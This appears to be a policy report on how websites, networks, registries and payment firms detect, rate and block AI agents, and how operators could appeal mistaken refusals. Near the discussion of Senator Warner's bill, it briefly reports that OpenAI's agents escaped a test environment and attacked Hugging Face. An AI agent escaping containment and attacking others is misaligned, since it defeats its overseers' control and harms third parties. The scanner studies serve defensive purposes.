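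Suppose customers entrust $10,000 a month to an agent that charges a 5% fee, and its operator could steal 80% of one month's money. Ignoring other costs, stealing brings in $8,000 instead of $500, a gain of $7,500. Losing the agent's reputation deters the operator only if starting again would cost more than 15 months of fees. A better reputation doesn't necessarily help, because it increases the amount the operator can steal as well as its future fees.

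Gatta and colleagues also consider making the agent deposit a stake that it loses if it cheats. A stake equal to 30% of the money it handles would reduce the gain from stealing to $4,500, or nine months of fees. But the stake ties up honest operators' money, and before an agent loses its stake, somebody has to decide whether it stole.

Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004 gives an agent an identity on the blockchain without tying that identity to any accountable person or company. A legally accountable operator has more to lose, because customers can sue it and platforms can ban it under its real name.

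### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that cheap names are only part of the problem, because agents lack the stable identity that reputation depends on. They give four reasons:

- An agent is a collection of replaceable parts, including a model, instructions, tools and memory. Changing any of them can change how it behaves.
- New instructions can give it a different persona, so its past conduct may not predict what it does next.
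- A bad rating doesn't teach the underlying model anything, so the agent doesn't experience it as a deterrent.
- Anyone can copy, replace or discard an agent.

They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct identities. The score is attached to a name, but you can't reliably tell from the name which identity will act. They conclude that agents need limits and monitoring while they work, because ratings given afterwards can't govern them.

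One developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread raised a more practical version of this objection. A trading agent might earn a score of 100 by making large profits, then lose money for its next owner because the market changed. Singh similarly warns that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so that earlier feedback no longer describes it.

The registry could instead attach the score to the agent's operator, much as Mastercard's list of terminated merchants records each business's owners. A restaurant's reputation can survive a change of chef because the owner has a reason to hire another good one. Hu and colleagues trace the conditions for reputation to having a body that persists and suffers. But a company has no body, and a poor credit rating still affects what it does because its owners lose money. Likewise, an operator can respond to bad ratings even if its agent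 can't.

This reply addresses deterrence better than prediction, because a good operator can still release a bad update. Ratings would be more informative if each recorded the agent's version, so that a scoring service could give less weight to ratings of old versions. An operator that had fixed a fault could then show that the complaints were about earlier software. The service could also keep a separate long-term record for each operator, so that operators could not escape bad ratings by releasing a trivial update.

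Attaching scores to operators would require operators to identify themselves to someone, which would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. It could also hold an operator responsible for abuse by one of its many users.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or completed task. The registry would have to verify this, because reviewers can currently claim anything. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment and the same share of those with no evidence. Verification would be difficult with today's payment systems. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a traceable payment, 668 referred to deposits into one shared escrow account, and the deposits didn't show which agent they were for. An operator could also pay itself through a fake customer and lose little more than the fees.

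Requiring reviewers to have paid the agent would exclude some of the people whose complaints matter most for decisions about access. If an agent overloads a website with requests, the website's operator hasn't bought anything from it. The registry could accept one of the agent's signed requests as proof that the agent visited the site, although the signature wouldn't prove that the agent misbehaved.

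Xiong and colleagues also suggest using the median rating instead of the average and limiting each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. With a median, an attacker needs roughly as many false ratings as there are honest ones, but for an agent with 1,552 ratings, that would still cost only about $4 on Base. The researchers therefore propose a combined limit for reviewers whose money came from the same source. If the source were an exchange, its honest customers would share that limit and need a way to object.

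In AgentValve, Zhang and colleagues instead limit how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Each participant has a limit on how far it trusts certain others. A payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller, with enough unused trust at every link. If honest participants have extended only two limits of $10 each to a cheat, honest buyers can't have more than $20 at risk in total, even if the cheat creates 10,000 identities that vouch for one another for $1,000 apiece.

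A payment reserves some of the trust along the chain until the buyer gives feedback. Neutral or positive feedback restores that trust, and negative feedback removes it permanently. A malicious buyer could therefore destroy trust with false complaints, but only after earning some by paying honest agents. If chains can have at most four links, each dollar paid this way can destroy no more than three dollars of trust between honest participants. AgentValve thus limits the harm from false complaints without anyone having to judge whether they are true.

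In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is a lot in a market where the median paid agent on Base had received $0.70 in total. The system also has to start with some participants that everyone assumes are honest. New sellers pay one of them to join, so these participants would have the power to decide who gets in.

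Commenters in the *ERC-8004* thread also suggested that agents deposit collateral and that independent jurors or validators decide disputes, with an agent losing part of its deposit if they find against it. Another suggestion would let an agent challenge a rating by posting a bond. Such a system would give operators the neutral decision the registry now lacks, provided the jurors were independent. If anonymous addresses could vote, someone could fill the jury with Sybils. A bond, like a refundable fee for appeals, would also deter some operators with good cases.

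An agent could also carry separate credentials for particular purposes, such as a certificate that an auditor has tested how it handles card details. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes credentials that would let an agent prove facts such as an audit score without putting its dealings with clients on the permanent public record. Ethereum's proposed *ERC-8126* would instead combine several security checks into one risk score from 0 to 100.

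Separate credentials suit access decisions better than a single risk score. A site that only lets agents read its pages needs to check whether an agent keeps its request rate reasonable, and the agent's trading record is irrelevant. If the site refuses an agent because it lacks a particular credential, the agent's operator also knows what to fix, which it couldn't learn from a risk score of 62. But someone has to issue each credential, and an operator that fails the issuer's test will need a way to appeal.

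## What the cases show about accuracy, and the rules that follow

The cases include five main kinds of mistake. A better classifier would mostly help with only one, which is putting an agent in the wrong category. The others come from poor records, overly broad penalties and unchecked accusations.

| Error | Examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | TransUnion's terrorist alerts, which matched names alone; allegedly, the traffic Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity | Confirming who acted before recording it |
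| Stale record | Blocklisted addresses that had passed to new customers; MATCH entries for faults a merchant had fixed | Expiry dates |
| Guilt by shared address or operator | UCEPROTECT's listings of whole networks; Google's warnings on all of Immich's sites | A narrower target |
| Wrong category | Immich's test pages, classed as deceptive; the little-used browsers that Cloudflare's checks blocked | Testing the classifier on harmless cases |
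| Fabricated evidence | Planted spamtrap hits; fake one-star reviews; false copyright notices on YouTube | Accepting reports only from parties with proven dealings |

These errors can compound, which is why Immich appears in two rows.

### Telling agents from people

Detectors are very accurate in the laboratory. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents and several older automation tools to their own test sites in January and February 2026. Their classifier identified the tool or person behind a visit 99.3% of the time using network, connection and browser signals, but only 59.6% of the time using network addresses alone. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two computers, so the study can't show how often the classifier would mistake other people for agents. Several tools also changed noticeably during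 the study.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a broader human sample. On a test site, 56 students and seven agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The classifier made almost no mistakes when it was trained and tested on the same tasks. On a task it hadn't seen, using only behaviour such as typing and scrolling, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both missed cases and false alarms. Adding browser details raised the score above 0.93, but the locally run agents shared three computers, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those computers.

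Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free controls, which fully blocked only Manus. The other six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare's directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself.

Many detectors have no category for agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that could only label a session "human" or "bot". Three of them labelled between 30% and 39% of 1,025 agent sessions as human. Adding an "agent" category eliminated those misses. But the agent sessions all came from Claude operating Chrome, the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, and the bots were simulated. The detectors with the added category may therefore have learned to distinguish the tasks as well as the visitors.

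Recognising an agent also doesn't show whether a site should let it in. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved AI agents on company computers, compares an agent with a harmless program that behaves identically but connects to a different remote service. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither. The paper argues that whether a tool is authorised depends on its identity and the company's policy, which a detector can't infer from behaviour.

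### Telling good from bad

Detectors are much less reliable at judging whether something is malicious. The closest measurements concern agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with code, that show an agent how to do a task. Online hubs distribute skills and scan them for malicious ones. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Some of the scanners rely on an AI model, which the researchers could change:

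| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod (fixed rules, no AI model) | 92.6% | 0% |
| skill-scanner, using Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter, using Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter, using GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

Hubs use the first two scanners. None of them uses skill-vetter, which had the best overall result.

More than a third of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues examined involved access to passwords, keys or local files. One scanner blocked a phone-call service's skill because it sent a key back to the service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same problem from the developers' side. A scanner rated 11 skills in its library critical, and eight of them fitted a known false-alarm pattern in which a skill reads its own key and calls its own service.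 A shopping agent that logs in for its user could look suspicious for similar reasons.

Other studies found even higher rates. In *MalTool* (2026), two scanners typically flagged between 30% and more than 50% of benign tools made for agents. Two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious. VirusTotal, a more cautious service, flagged none of the benign tools.

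These percentages don't apply directly to websites. A scanner can read an entire skill, while a website's operator sees only what an agent does on the site. But the operator can wait for actual misconduct, such as too many requests, instead of guessing at intentions.

### Five checks, or one list shared by five sites

A gatekeeper worried about missing abuse may add more checks. Suppose a site runs five independent checks, each of which wrongly flags 1% of harmless agents, and blocks any agent that is flagged even once. A harmless agent passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The site therefore rejects 4.9% of harmless agents, although each vendor can still advertise a 1% false-positive rate.

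Requiring two checks to agree would cut wrongful rejections to about 0.1% but miss more abuse. If each check catches 60% of abusive agents, blocking on any single flag stops 99% of them, and requiring two flags stops 91%. Requiring two flags may be worthwhile on a site where agents only read pages, but not at a checkout.

Scanners often disagree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills, but only 33 skills were flagged by all five. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 81.9% of flags came from only one of three scanners. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the scanners look for different threats. Agreement can still be evidence that a flag is correct. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), only three of the 133 skills that two detectors both flagged were false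 alarms, while one detector acting alone produced 20 of the study's 27 false alarms.

Agreement means much less when the checks share a source. If five sites consult the same list, their five refusals are one decision repeated. Suppose a million harmless agents each visit five sites, and each site wrongly refuses 1% of them:

| | Refused by at least one site | Refused by all five | Total refusals |
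|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 49,010 | Almost none | 50,000 |
| One shared list | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The shared list affects fewer agents, but those agents are refused by every site they try. When sites decide independently, an agent refused by one site has a 99% chance of being accepted by the next.

Hiring offers evidence of this effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million job applications to 156 employers that used the same screening company. Applicants would each have to apply for 25 positions to keep the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The company trained different models for most positions, so applicants had some chance of a different decision, whereas a site that copies a list's entries repeats the list's decision.

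Refusals of AI agents are similarly concentrated. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 4,705 popular sites under various names in October 2026. When a site accepted a browser, it refused an otherwise identical request bearing an AI company's name 18% to 28% of the time. Two network companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name, 726 refused all eight, so switching to another company's agent would often fail too.

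Sharing also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms through a quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. A shared list can draw on more evidence than a small site could collect, and one correction can restore access everywhere if sites keep their copies current. These benefits justify sharing evidence, but an entry on a widely used list should require stronger proof than a single site's decision because a mistake does more damage.

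### A stated purpose and an error measure to match

A gatekeeper should say what it is trying to stop and measure its mistakes against that purpose. A site that wants to stop fraud, for example, should measure how many harmless agents it refuses. If it buys a detector that recognises every agent perfectly and blocks everything the detector recognises, the vendor will report no errors even though the site refuses every harmless agent.

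The rule also exposes labels that nobody can test, such as "potentially unwanted". It would do little against United's ban, since an airline can openly say that it wants to exclude all unauthorised agents. United could still measure how often its controls stop human customers or tools the ban was never meant to cover.

### Evidence tied to a verified identity

Before recording misconduct against an operator, a gatekeeper should confirm from signatures and the site's logs that the operator's agent was responsible. It may still have to block unsigned traffic during an attack, but it shouldn't add that traffic to the record of whichever company the sender names.

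Chen and colleagues' results support this distinction. Their requests carried AI companies' names but didn't come from those companies, so many of the refusals correctly blocked impostors. The researchers then asked Anthropic's real page-fetching service to retrieve 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. The service received 77% of the pages, the sites blocked only 2%, and the service itself declined to fetch most of the rest. This is good evidence that verification helps, though it covers only one large company's service.

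Verification would have prevented TransUnion's name-matching errors and would make fake complaints harder to file. To protect people who need anonymity, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold an agent's identity information and release it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

### Expiry dates

An entry should expire when its evidence is no longer a good guide to current behaviour. An entry about an address that is reassigned daily should expire much sooner than one based on a court finding of fraud.

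For agents, a software update may be a better cutoff for old records than a date. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 14 AI models from their clicks and timing. The best F1 score was 0.96 when the software the models used to control the browser stayed the same, but performance fell to near chance when it changed. The study measured recognisable habits, not safety, but it shows how much an agent's conduct can change even when its model stays the same.

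An abusive operator could exploit expiry by waiting out a penalty or releasing a trivial update to clear it. A gatekeeper can respond by making entries last longer for repeated offences, but it should count only offences it has confirmed, so that two false alarms like Immich's don't lead to a longer entry.

### The narrowest effective target

If five of a service's 10,000 users are abusive, blocking the service shuts out 9,995 others. A site should act against the individual abusive users first. Another reason to do so, from Chan and colleagues, is that two instances of an agent can run on the same model yet have different users and behave differently.

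UCEPROTECT's network-wide listings would fail this test. The browser makers' removal of DigiNotar would pass, because the company couldn't identify all its false certificates. A gatekeeper may likewise have to block a whole agent service if the operator can't separate its abusive users from the rest, or refuses to act after a warning. The block on the whole service should end once the operator can isolate the abusive users.

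### False-positive rates by type of operator

In the hiring data, every racial group's overall selection rate was at least 80% of the highest group's, so none fell below the usual American threshold for concern. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of those with enough data. Because overall rates can hide such disparities, a gatekeeper should publish separate rates for large and small operators, for agents on rented servers and on users' own computers, and for accessibility tools.

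Estimating those rates requires adequate samples. The usual formula for the number of cases is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the expected rate, e is the margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005², or about 1,520 randomly sampled harmless cases. Only about 15 of them would be false positives, so a smaller sample could easily give a misleading result. Estimating the rate separately for five types of operator would take about 7,600 cases. The gatekeeper also learns little about other operators from repeated sessions with one, so each sample should include many operators.

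Published tests often leave a scanner's false-positive rate uncertain. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false positives among 270 benign skills, which is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as 1.4%. The researchers also generated those skills to be harmless, and they acknowledge that real ones would be a harder test. The scanner in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) wrongly flagged five of 60 benign skills, so its true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 18%.

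### Notice of material model changes

An operator can lose access because the gatekeeper changed its software. When Yang and colleagues switched the scanner skill-vetter from the DeepSeek-V4 model to GPT-5.4 and tested it on the same skills, it flagged 182 benign skills instead of 42 and caught only 19 more malicious ones.

Before a material change, a gatekeeper should run the old and new versions on the same test cases, then announce the date and the effect on error rates, and keep the old version available for comparison. A change could count as material if it doubled the false-positive rate for any type of operator. This procedure wouldn't work for a detector that adjusts itself continuously, as Cloudflare plans for Adaptive Intelligence. Cloudflare could instead publish its recent error rates regularly and send an alert when they jump.

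### Objections to measuring accuracy

**Even researchers disagree about what is malicious.** Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, and agreed with that label for only 95. They reclassified 34 as benign and the rest as risky or suspicious. A website has even less evidence when it blocks an agent before the agent does anything.

Gatekeepers should test their systems' accuracy even when some cases are uncertain, and report those cases separately. They can check some facts directly, such as whether an agent exceeded a request limit. They can also send harmless test agents through their own systems and count how many get blocked. Test agents may be easier to classify than real ones, so gatekeepers would still need to review some real cases. If a gatekeeper can't tell whether an agent is abusive, it should label the agent "unverified".

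Attackers will adapt, so detectors need frequent updates, and advance notice of an urgent fix could help an attacker. In an emergency, the gatekeeper could make the change first and give notice afterwards. Publishing a false-positive rate for small operators doesn't reveal which signals the detector uses. Because attackers keep changing their methods, last year's accuracy may no longer hold, which makes regular testing more necessary.

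**Small sites can't review that many cases.** Reviewing 1,520 cases at five minutes each would take about 127 hours, and a small site may not get 1,520 agent visits in a year. A gatekeeper that knows its total traffic can save work by reviewing a random sample of its blocks. In the first section's example of 29,600 blocks, a sample of about 340 would take about 28 hours to review and would put the false-positive rate between roughly 0.85% and 1.15%.

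Most small sites shouldn't have to do even that, because they buy their detector from a company that can pool results across thousands of customers. In Chen and colleagues' sample, testing just Cloudflare and Akamai would have covered three-quarters of the refusals. The site would still need to state its purpose and choose its settings, since the supplier can't decide for it which agents to admit.

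## What the cases show about appeals, capture and extortion, and the rules that follow

Even a much better classifier will make mistakes, and the people it harms need a way to get them corrected. In most of the cases so far, they could complain only to the company that made the decision.

### Who could appeal, and with what effect

| System | Who could object, and to whom | Time for an answer | What winning achieved |
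|---|---|---|---|
| US credit files | Consumer to the bureau, then a court | 30 days, sometimes 45 | The bureau had to correct or delete the entry |
| MATCH | Merchant to the acquirer that listed it | 30 days | Removal from the list, if the acquirer admitted an error |
| Email blocklists | Sender to the publisher | Two to seven days under the engineers' guide, which nobody enforces | Mail got through again to servers using the list |
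| Google Safe Browsing | Site owner to Google | A day to a few weeks | The warning went away, but could return |
| Browser root stores | Certificate authority to the browser maker, in public | About a month for Entrust to make its case | The authority would have kept its place |
| EU platforms | User to the platform, then an outside body | Varies | The platform could ignore the outside body |
| Cloudflare's verified bots | Operator to Cloudflare's support staff | No stated deadline | Cloudflare decided |
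| WhatsApp | AI companies to competition authorities | Almost five months from the start of the ban | A binding order let them all back in |
| ERC-8004 ratings | Nobody, though the operator could post a reply | None | The rating stayed |

None of these systems offered an appeal that was fast, neutral and binding. Companies that reviewed their own decisions could answer within days. The European Commission was neutral and its order bound Meta, but the developer of a small assistant might have gone out of business while waiting. The EU's outside appeal bodies are neutral too, but Meta followed one body's recommendations in only about 13% of cases.

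*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a stricter standard for appeals. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the records, and the company must answer substantial points and must not choose which cases the reviewers hear. The paper warns that without these conditions, the public learns from appeals that process is only for show. This warning fits the Dublin appeals centre's disputes over suspended Meta accounts, in which Meta rarely supplied the evidence.

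Deadlines for answering complaints matter less than they seem to, because they usually start running only when someone complains. The British company that Barclays put on the terminated merchant list didn't find out for 26 months, and a 30-day limit on answers would not have helped it during that time. The credit bureaus' deadline is useful mainly because a separate notice tells people they have something to complain about.

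Speed still matters a lot. *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo, 2020) reports that eBay studied why most buyers and sellers kept using the site after a dispute, and found that a timely resolution mattered more than winning. An operator that has lost access to thousands of sites would probably care more about the result than an eBay buyer does, but it may not survive long enough to benefit from a correct decision.

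Some email blocklists remove entries for minor faults on request. They don't have to choose between speed and neutrality, because removal doesn't require anyone to judge the case.

### Who paid, and who gained from a bad listing

| System | Main source of money | Who could gain from a bad listing or grade |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | Heavy users of its list | Nobody obvious |
| UCEPROTECT | Listed senders who paid to get out early | Whoever sold the early exits |
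| Los Angeles Better Business Bureau | Businesses that paid for accreditation | The branch, when a low grade persuaded an owner to join |
| Malwarebytes | Buyers of its security software | Malwarebytes, if a competitor lost sales |
| Adblock Plus | Large companies on its allowlist | Its developer, Eyeo, because blocked companies had a reason to pay |
| Browser makers | Other business, such as search | Google, which also runs a certificate authority |
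| EU appeal bodies | Platforms, whether they won or lost | The bodies, if easy wins attracted more cases |
| Cloudflare | Websites that buy its services | Cloudflare, where it competes with operators it judges |

A decider that depends on fees from the firms it approves has a reason to be lenient, as the Los Angeles bureau was when it accredited a company named after Hamas. Charging for release gives a decider a reason to be harsh, or at least careless. Eyeo had both incentives, since it could earn more by loosening its criteria for companies that paid and by continuing to block those that didn't.

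Spamhaus had the best arrangement because its paying customers lost wanted mail when it made mistakes. The same arrangement works less well for bot detectors because the websites that pay for them rarely hear about the detectors' mistakes.

Outsiders can also abuse a decider's process when the decider gains nothing from the abuse. Google didn't profit from fake one-star reviews, nor YouTube from false copyright notices, but both had made it easy to accuse someone and slow to clear the accused. Mastercard's penalties for acquirers create a milder pressure toward easy accusations and slow clearance.

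There is little evidence of bad motives. No court found extortion by Yelp, UCEPROTECT or the man YouTube sued, and the best study of Yelp found no favouritism towards advertisers. This is a good reason to regulate the incentive instead of the motive. A regulator needs only a price list to enforce a ban on removal fees, whereas it would have to show why somebody made an entry to prove extortion.

### Proposals for contesting automated decisions

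Danielle Citron, a law professor, developed the idea of "technological due process" in 2008, after automated American benefits systems had cut people's payments without giving a reason. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) explains that the developers had often left out audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each decision. Without them, even the agencies couldn't say what had happened. Technological due process requires an audit trail that nobody can alter afterwards.

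An appeal that uncovers a software fault can prevent the same mistake in every later case, whereas a hearing about one person's medical reports helps only that person. This changes how the Mathews test weighs the cost of a hearing. If an expert charges $20,000 to find a fault that would have caused 5,000 wrong refusals, the cost is $4 per refusal, even though $20,000 would seem absurd in a dispute over any one of them.

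Citron and Pasquale apply this thinking to private scores such as credit ratings, and propose different rights at each of four stages:

1. When a company gathers data, people should be able to inspect it, correct it and learn where it came from.
2. When the company calculates a score, the method should be open to inspection, or to a closed expert review if a trade secret deserves protection.
3. When it passes the score on, it should tell the person.
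4. When others use the score in critical settings such as employment or insurance, the system should need a licence and regular audits.

The notice at the third stage would help operators most, because they often can't tell which sites have seen a bad score.

Van Loo concentrates on what happens after a decision. He proposes that Congress make each large platform pay for an outside appeals body without controlling its budget or choosing its judges. Or one body could serve a whole industry, funded by each company in proportion to its revenue. Users would have to try the platform's own process first, and the outside body would hear only some of the remaining cases. Its published decisions would guide how platforms handle the rest. Israeli insurers already use Benoam, a private online system, for disputes over minor car damage, and it publishes its major decisions without names. An industry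 body would suit agents better than a separate body for each company, because an operator may be in dispute with a site, a network company and a payment firm over the same incident.

Van Loo also wants limits on suspending a legitimate account before anyone has investigated. He cites *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), in which a shop used a Florida law to have a sheriff seize, without a hearing, a stove that a woman had bought on credit. The Supreme Court held that due process protected her possession of the stove. Van Loo would let platforms act immediately against harassment or dangerous products, but in most other cases he would require them to try lesser penalties before a ban.

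*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations for government systems. It says that a system must be able to reproduce a disputed decision from the same inputs, so its owner has to keep old versions. It also recommends treating a high rate of challenges as a sign of a possible fault, and planning from the start how to abandon a system that proves impossible to contest. The legal argument rests on duties that bind only governments, but the same group's Lawfare essay on contestability adds that the recommendations should guide private companies too.

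### Proposals written for agents

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving users a presumptive right to send an agent anywhere they may go themselves. Agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms would have to disclose what they block and why. Platforms could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and only in the least restrictive way that works. Server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy would be legitimate grounds. Protecting a platform's competitive position or preventing speculative harms probably would not be.

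To read pages that are open to anonymous readers, an agent would only have to show that some user had authorised it, without naming the user. This would avoid much of the loss of privacy that comes with identifying agents.

Two other papers deal with who should settle disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements covering agents specify in advance the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and the period for cancelling a high-value commitment. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which is mainly about science done by AI agents, argues that authority to judge others should depend on a recorded history of good decisions. It also warns that an appeal can repeat the original bias unless it is independent. A reviewer who only reruns the same detector would not be independent in this sense.

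US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the draft covers social media, e-commerce, personal finance and AI services with more than 50 million US users a month. It would require these services to maintain an interface through which users could delegate tasks to an agent. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents that act like fiduciaries, meaning that they put the user's interests first.

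Such a registry would itself become a powerful gatekeeper. If a federal agency ran it, the Fifth Amendment might entitle an operator to a hearing before removal, whereas an operator that loses Cloudflare's verified status has no such claim.

Gatekeepers also need emergency powers, because it would be unreasonable to expect them to give a week's notice before blocking agents that are attacking them. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later investigation found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

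### A graded scheme for refused agents

The cases don't justify the same procedure for every refusal. Public Knowledge's *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021), which argues for due process on dominant platforms, looks at how important the platform is and how seriously it can harm a user. Applied to agents, that suggests four levels:

| Decision | Notice and reasons | Access in the meantime | Human review | Outside appeal |
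|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site refuses an agent | An automatic code naming the company that refused and the general reason | None | Only if a user has lost money or an account | None beyond existing law |
| A shared blocklist adds an operator | A direct message giving the conduct, dates and sites involved | Removal from the blocklist on request, for a first minor fault | Within 7 days | Within 30 days, if many sites use the list |
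| A network company changes a default or removes a service from its allowlist | For a default, 30 days' public notice. For a named service, the evidence and 7 days' warning | For a named service, access at a reduced request rate | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
| A payment firm cuts off an operator | The disputed transactions, before the cut-off takes effect | Payments continue, with part of the money held back | Within 2 working days | Within 14 days, with a binding result |

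The periods are judgements, guided by those used in email, credit reporting and card payments. A gatekeeper facing an attack or fraud in progress could act first at any level, but would then have to provide a human review within two working days.

A single site owes the least because the user can usually go elsewhere or do the task by hand. The code takes almost no effort to send, and it shows which company to ask. A site with tens of millions of users should count as a network here, since losing access to it could harm an operator as much as losing access to a network.

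A shared list owes more because one entry closes many doors, and its publisher should send corrections to everyone who copies its entries.

A network default is partly a general rule. A company that decides to block all agents on pages with ads isn't accusing anyone, so it owes the public advance notice and a chance to comment, but not individual hearings. But removing a named service from an allowlist for misconduct is an accusation, so the operator should get a chance to answer it.

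Payment firms should owe the most due process. The Colorado restaurant on the terminated merchant list needed more than three years to find a new bank. Unlike other disputes, payment disputes also allow the firm to hold back some of the money to cover refunds while sales continue. Van Loo notes that American law already protects cardholders in a similar way, by barring a card company from collecting a disputed charge until it has resolved the dispute.

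A gatekeeper can follow the longer procedures only if it knows whom to contact, so an unsigned agent would get only the code. That would give operators a reason to identify their agents, a reason Perplexity lacked in its dispute with Amazon.

### One wrongly removed service

Suppose a travel agent service earns $10,000 a day, including $4,000 through sites behind one network company. The service runs on rented browsers. Another customer of the rental firm copies two million pages in a day, and the network company blames the travel service.

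On day 0, the network company sends the operator the times, addresses and sites involved. It warns that it will remove the service from its allowlist in seven days, and immediately lowers the service's request limit. The lower limit costs the operator a quarter of its bookings through those sites, or $1,000 a day.

The operator replies on day 2. It signs every request, and its logs show 60,000 that day, all signed. On day 6 a reviewer who had no part in the first decision finds that the two million requests were unsigned and that the rental firm attributes them to someone else. The reviewer cancels the removal, restores the limit and sends the correction to every list that copied the warning.

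Meanwhile, a payment firm has seen the warning and wants to stop the operator's card payments. The scheme allows this only if the firm identifies suspicious transactions itself. It has none, and copying web pages isn't evidence of card fraud, so the payments continue.

The mistake costs the operator $6,000. If the network company had blocked the service without explanation, the operator might have spent ten days looking for a bug and another 30 waiting for an answer, at a cost of $4,000 a day, or $160,000 in total.

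If the reviewer had upheld the removal, the operator could have appealed to the outside body, which would have decided by day 30 whether to restore the service. The outside body should also be able to extend the reduced access if the operator has a plausible case.

Reduced access helps guilty services too. It saves an innocent operator $3,000 a day compared with a full block. If a third of removals are wrong, as in the classifier example at the start, the expected saving is $1,000 a day per removal. The policy then does more good than harm as long as a guilty service causes less than $1,500 of damage a day at the lower rate, because two-thirds of $1,500 is also $1,000. Copying pages slowly will often cause less damage than that. Fraudulent purchases could cause more within minutes, so a gatekeeper needs to be able to stop an agent's purchases while still letting it read.

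### Oversight of the gatekeepers

List-makers should never charge for removal from a blocklist, even for faster service. An outside appeals body could ask for a small deposit, refundable if the operator wins, because the money wouldn't go to whoever made the entry. The deposit should be the same for every operator, however much they stand to lose.

Staff who sell services shouldn't be able to see or change ratings, and an auditor should be able to confirm that they can't. A company that sells its own agents, or a browser for agents, should disclose that it competes with the operators it judges. Disclosure alone does little to help those operators, so their disputes with the company should go straight to outside review.

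Gatekeepers should also publish a log of their decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. The record of rule changes is the most useful part, because a company can reverse a decision without fixing its cause, as Google did with Immich. A log could spread false accusations, so it should leave out operators' names until the review ends, unless users need an urgent warning.

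Zhang and colleagues warn against turning a public reputation score directly into a decision to pay. A log entry should not be turned directly into a decision either. It is evidence of what a gatekeeper decided, and others should be able to see the gatekeeper's reasons before relying on it.

Auditors need more access than the public does. Citron and Pasquale would let the Federal Trade Commission inspect credit-scoring code, data and programmers' notes, and run invented cases through the software. Van Loo proposes that regulators also sample the records of disputes. The US Department of Transportation does something like this with airlines, which must keep passengers' complaints. After reviewing those complaints, it fined Delta $750,000 for bumping passengers without first asking for volunteers or offering enough compensation, a pattern that an individual passenger would have struggled to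 prove.

Competition between list-makers could reduce the need for procedural rules. *Tech Platforms as Tribunals* (Van Loo, 2022) argues that platforms facing intense competition are less likely to need them. But websites choose the detector and agent operators suffer from its mistakes, so a vendor might win customers by blocking too much. Competition would help more if vendors published their false-positive rates and sites could switch lists easily, which Cloudflare's open registry format is meant to allow.

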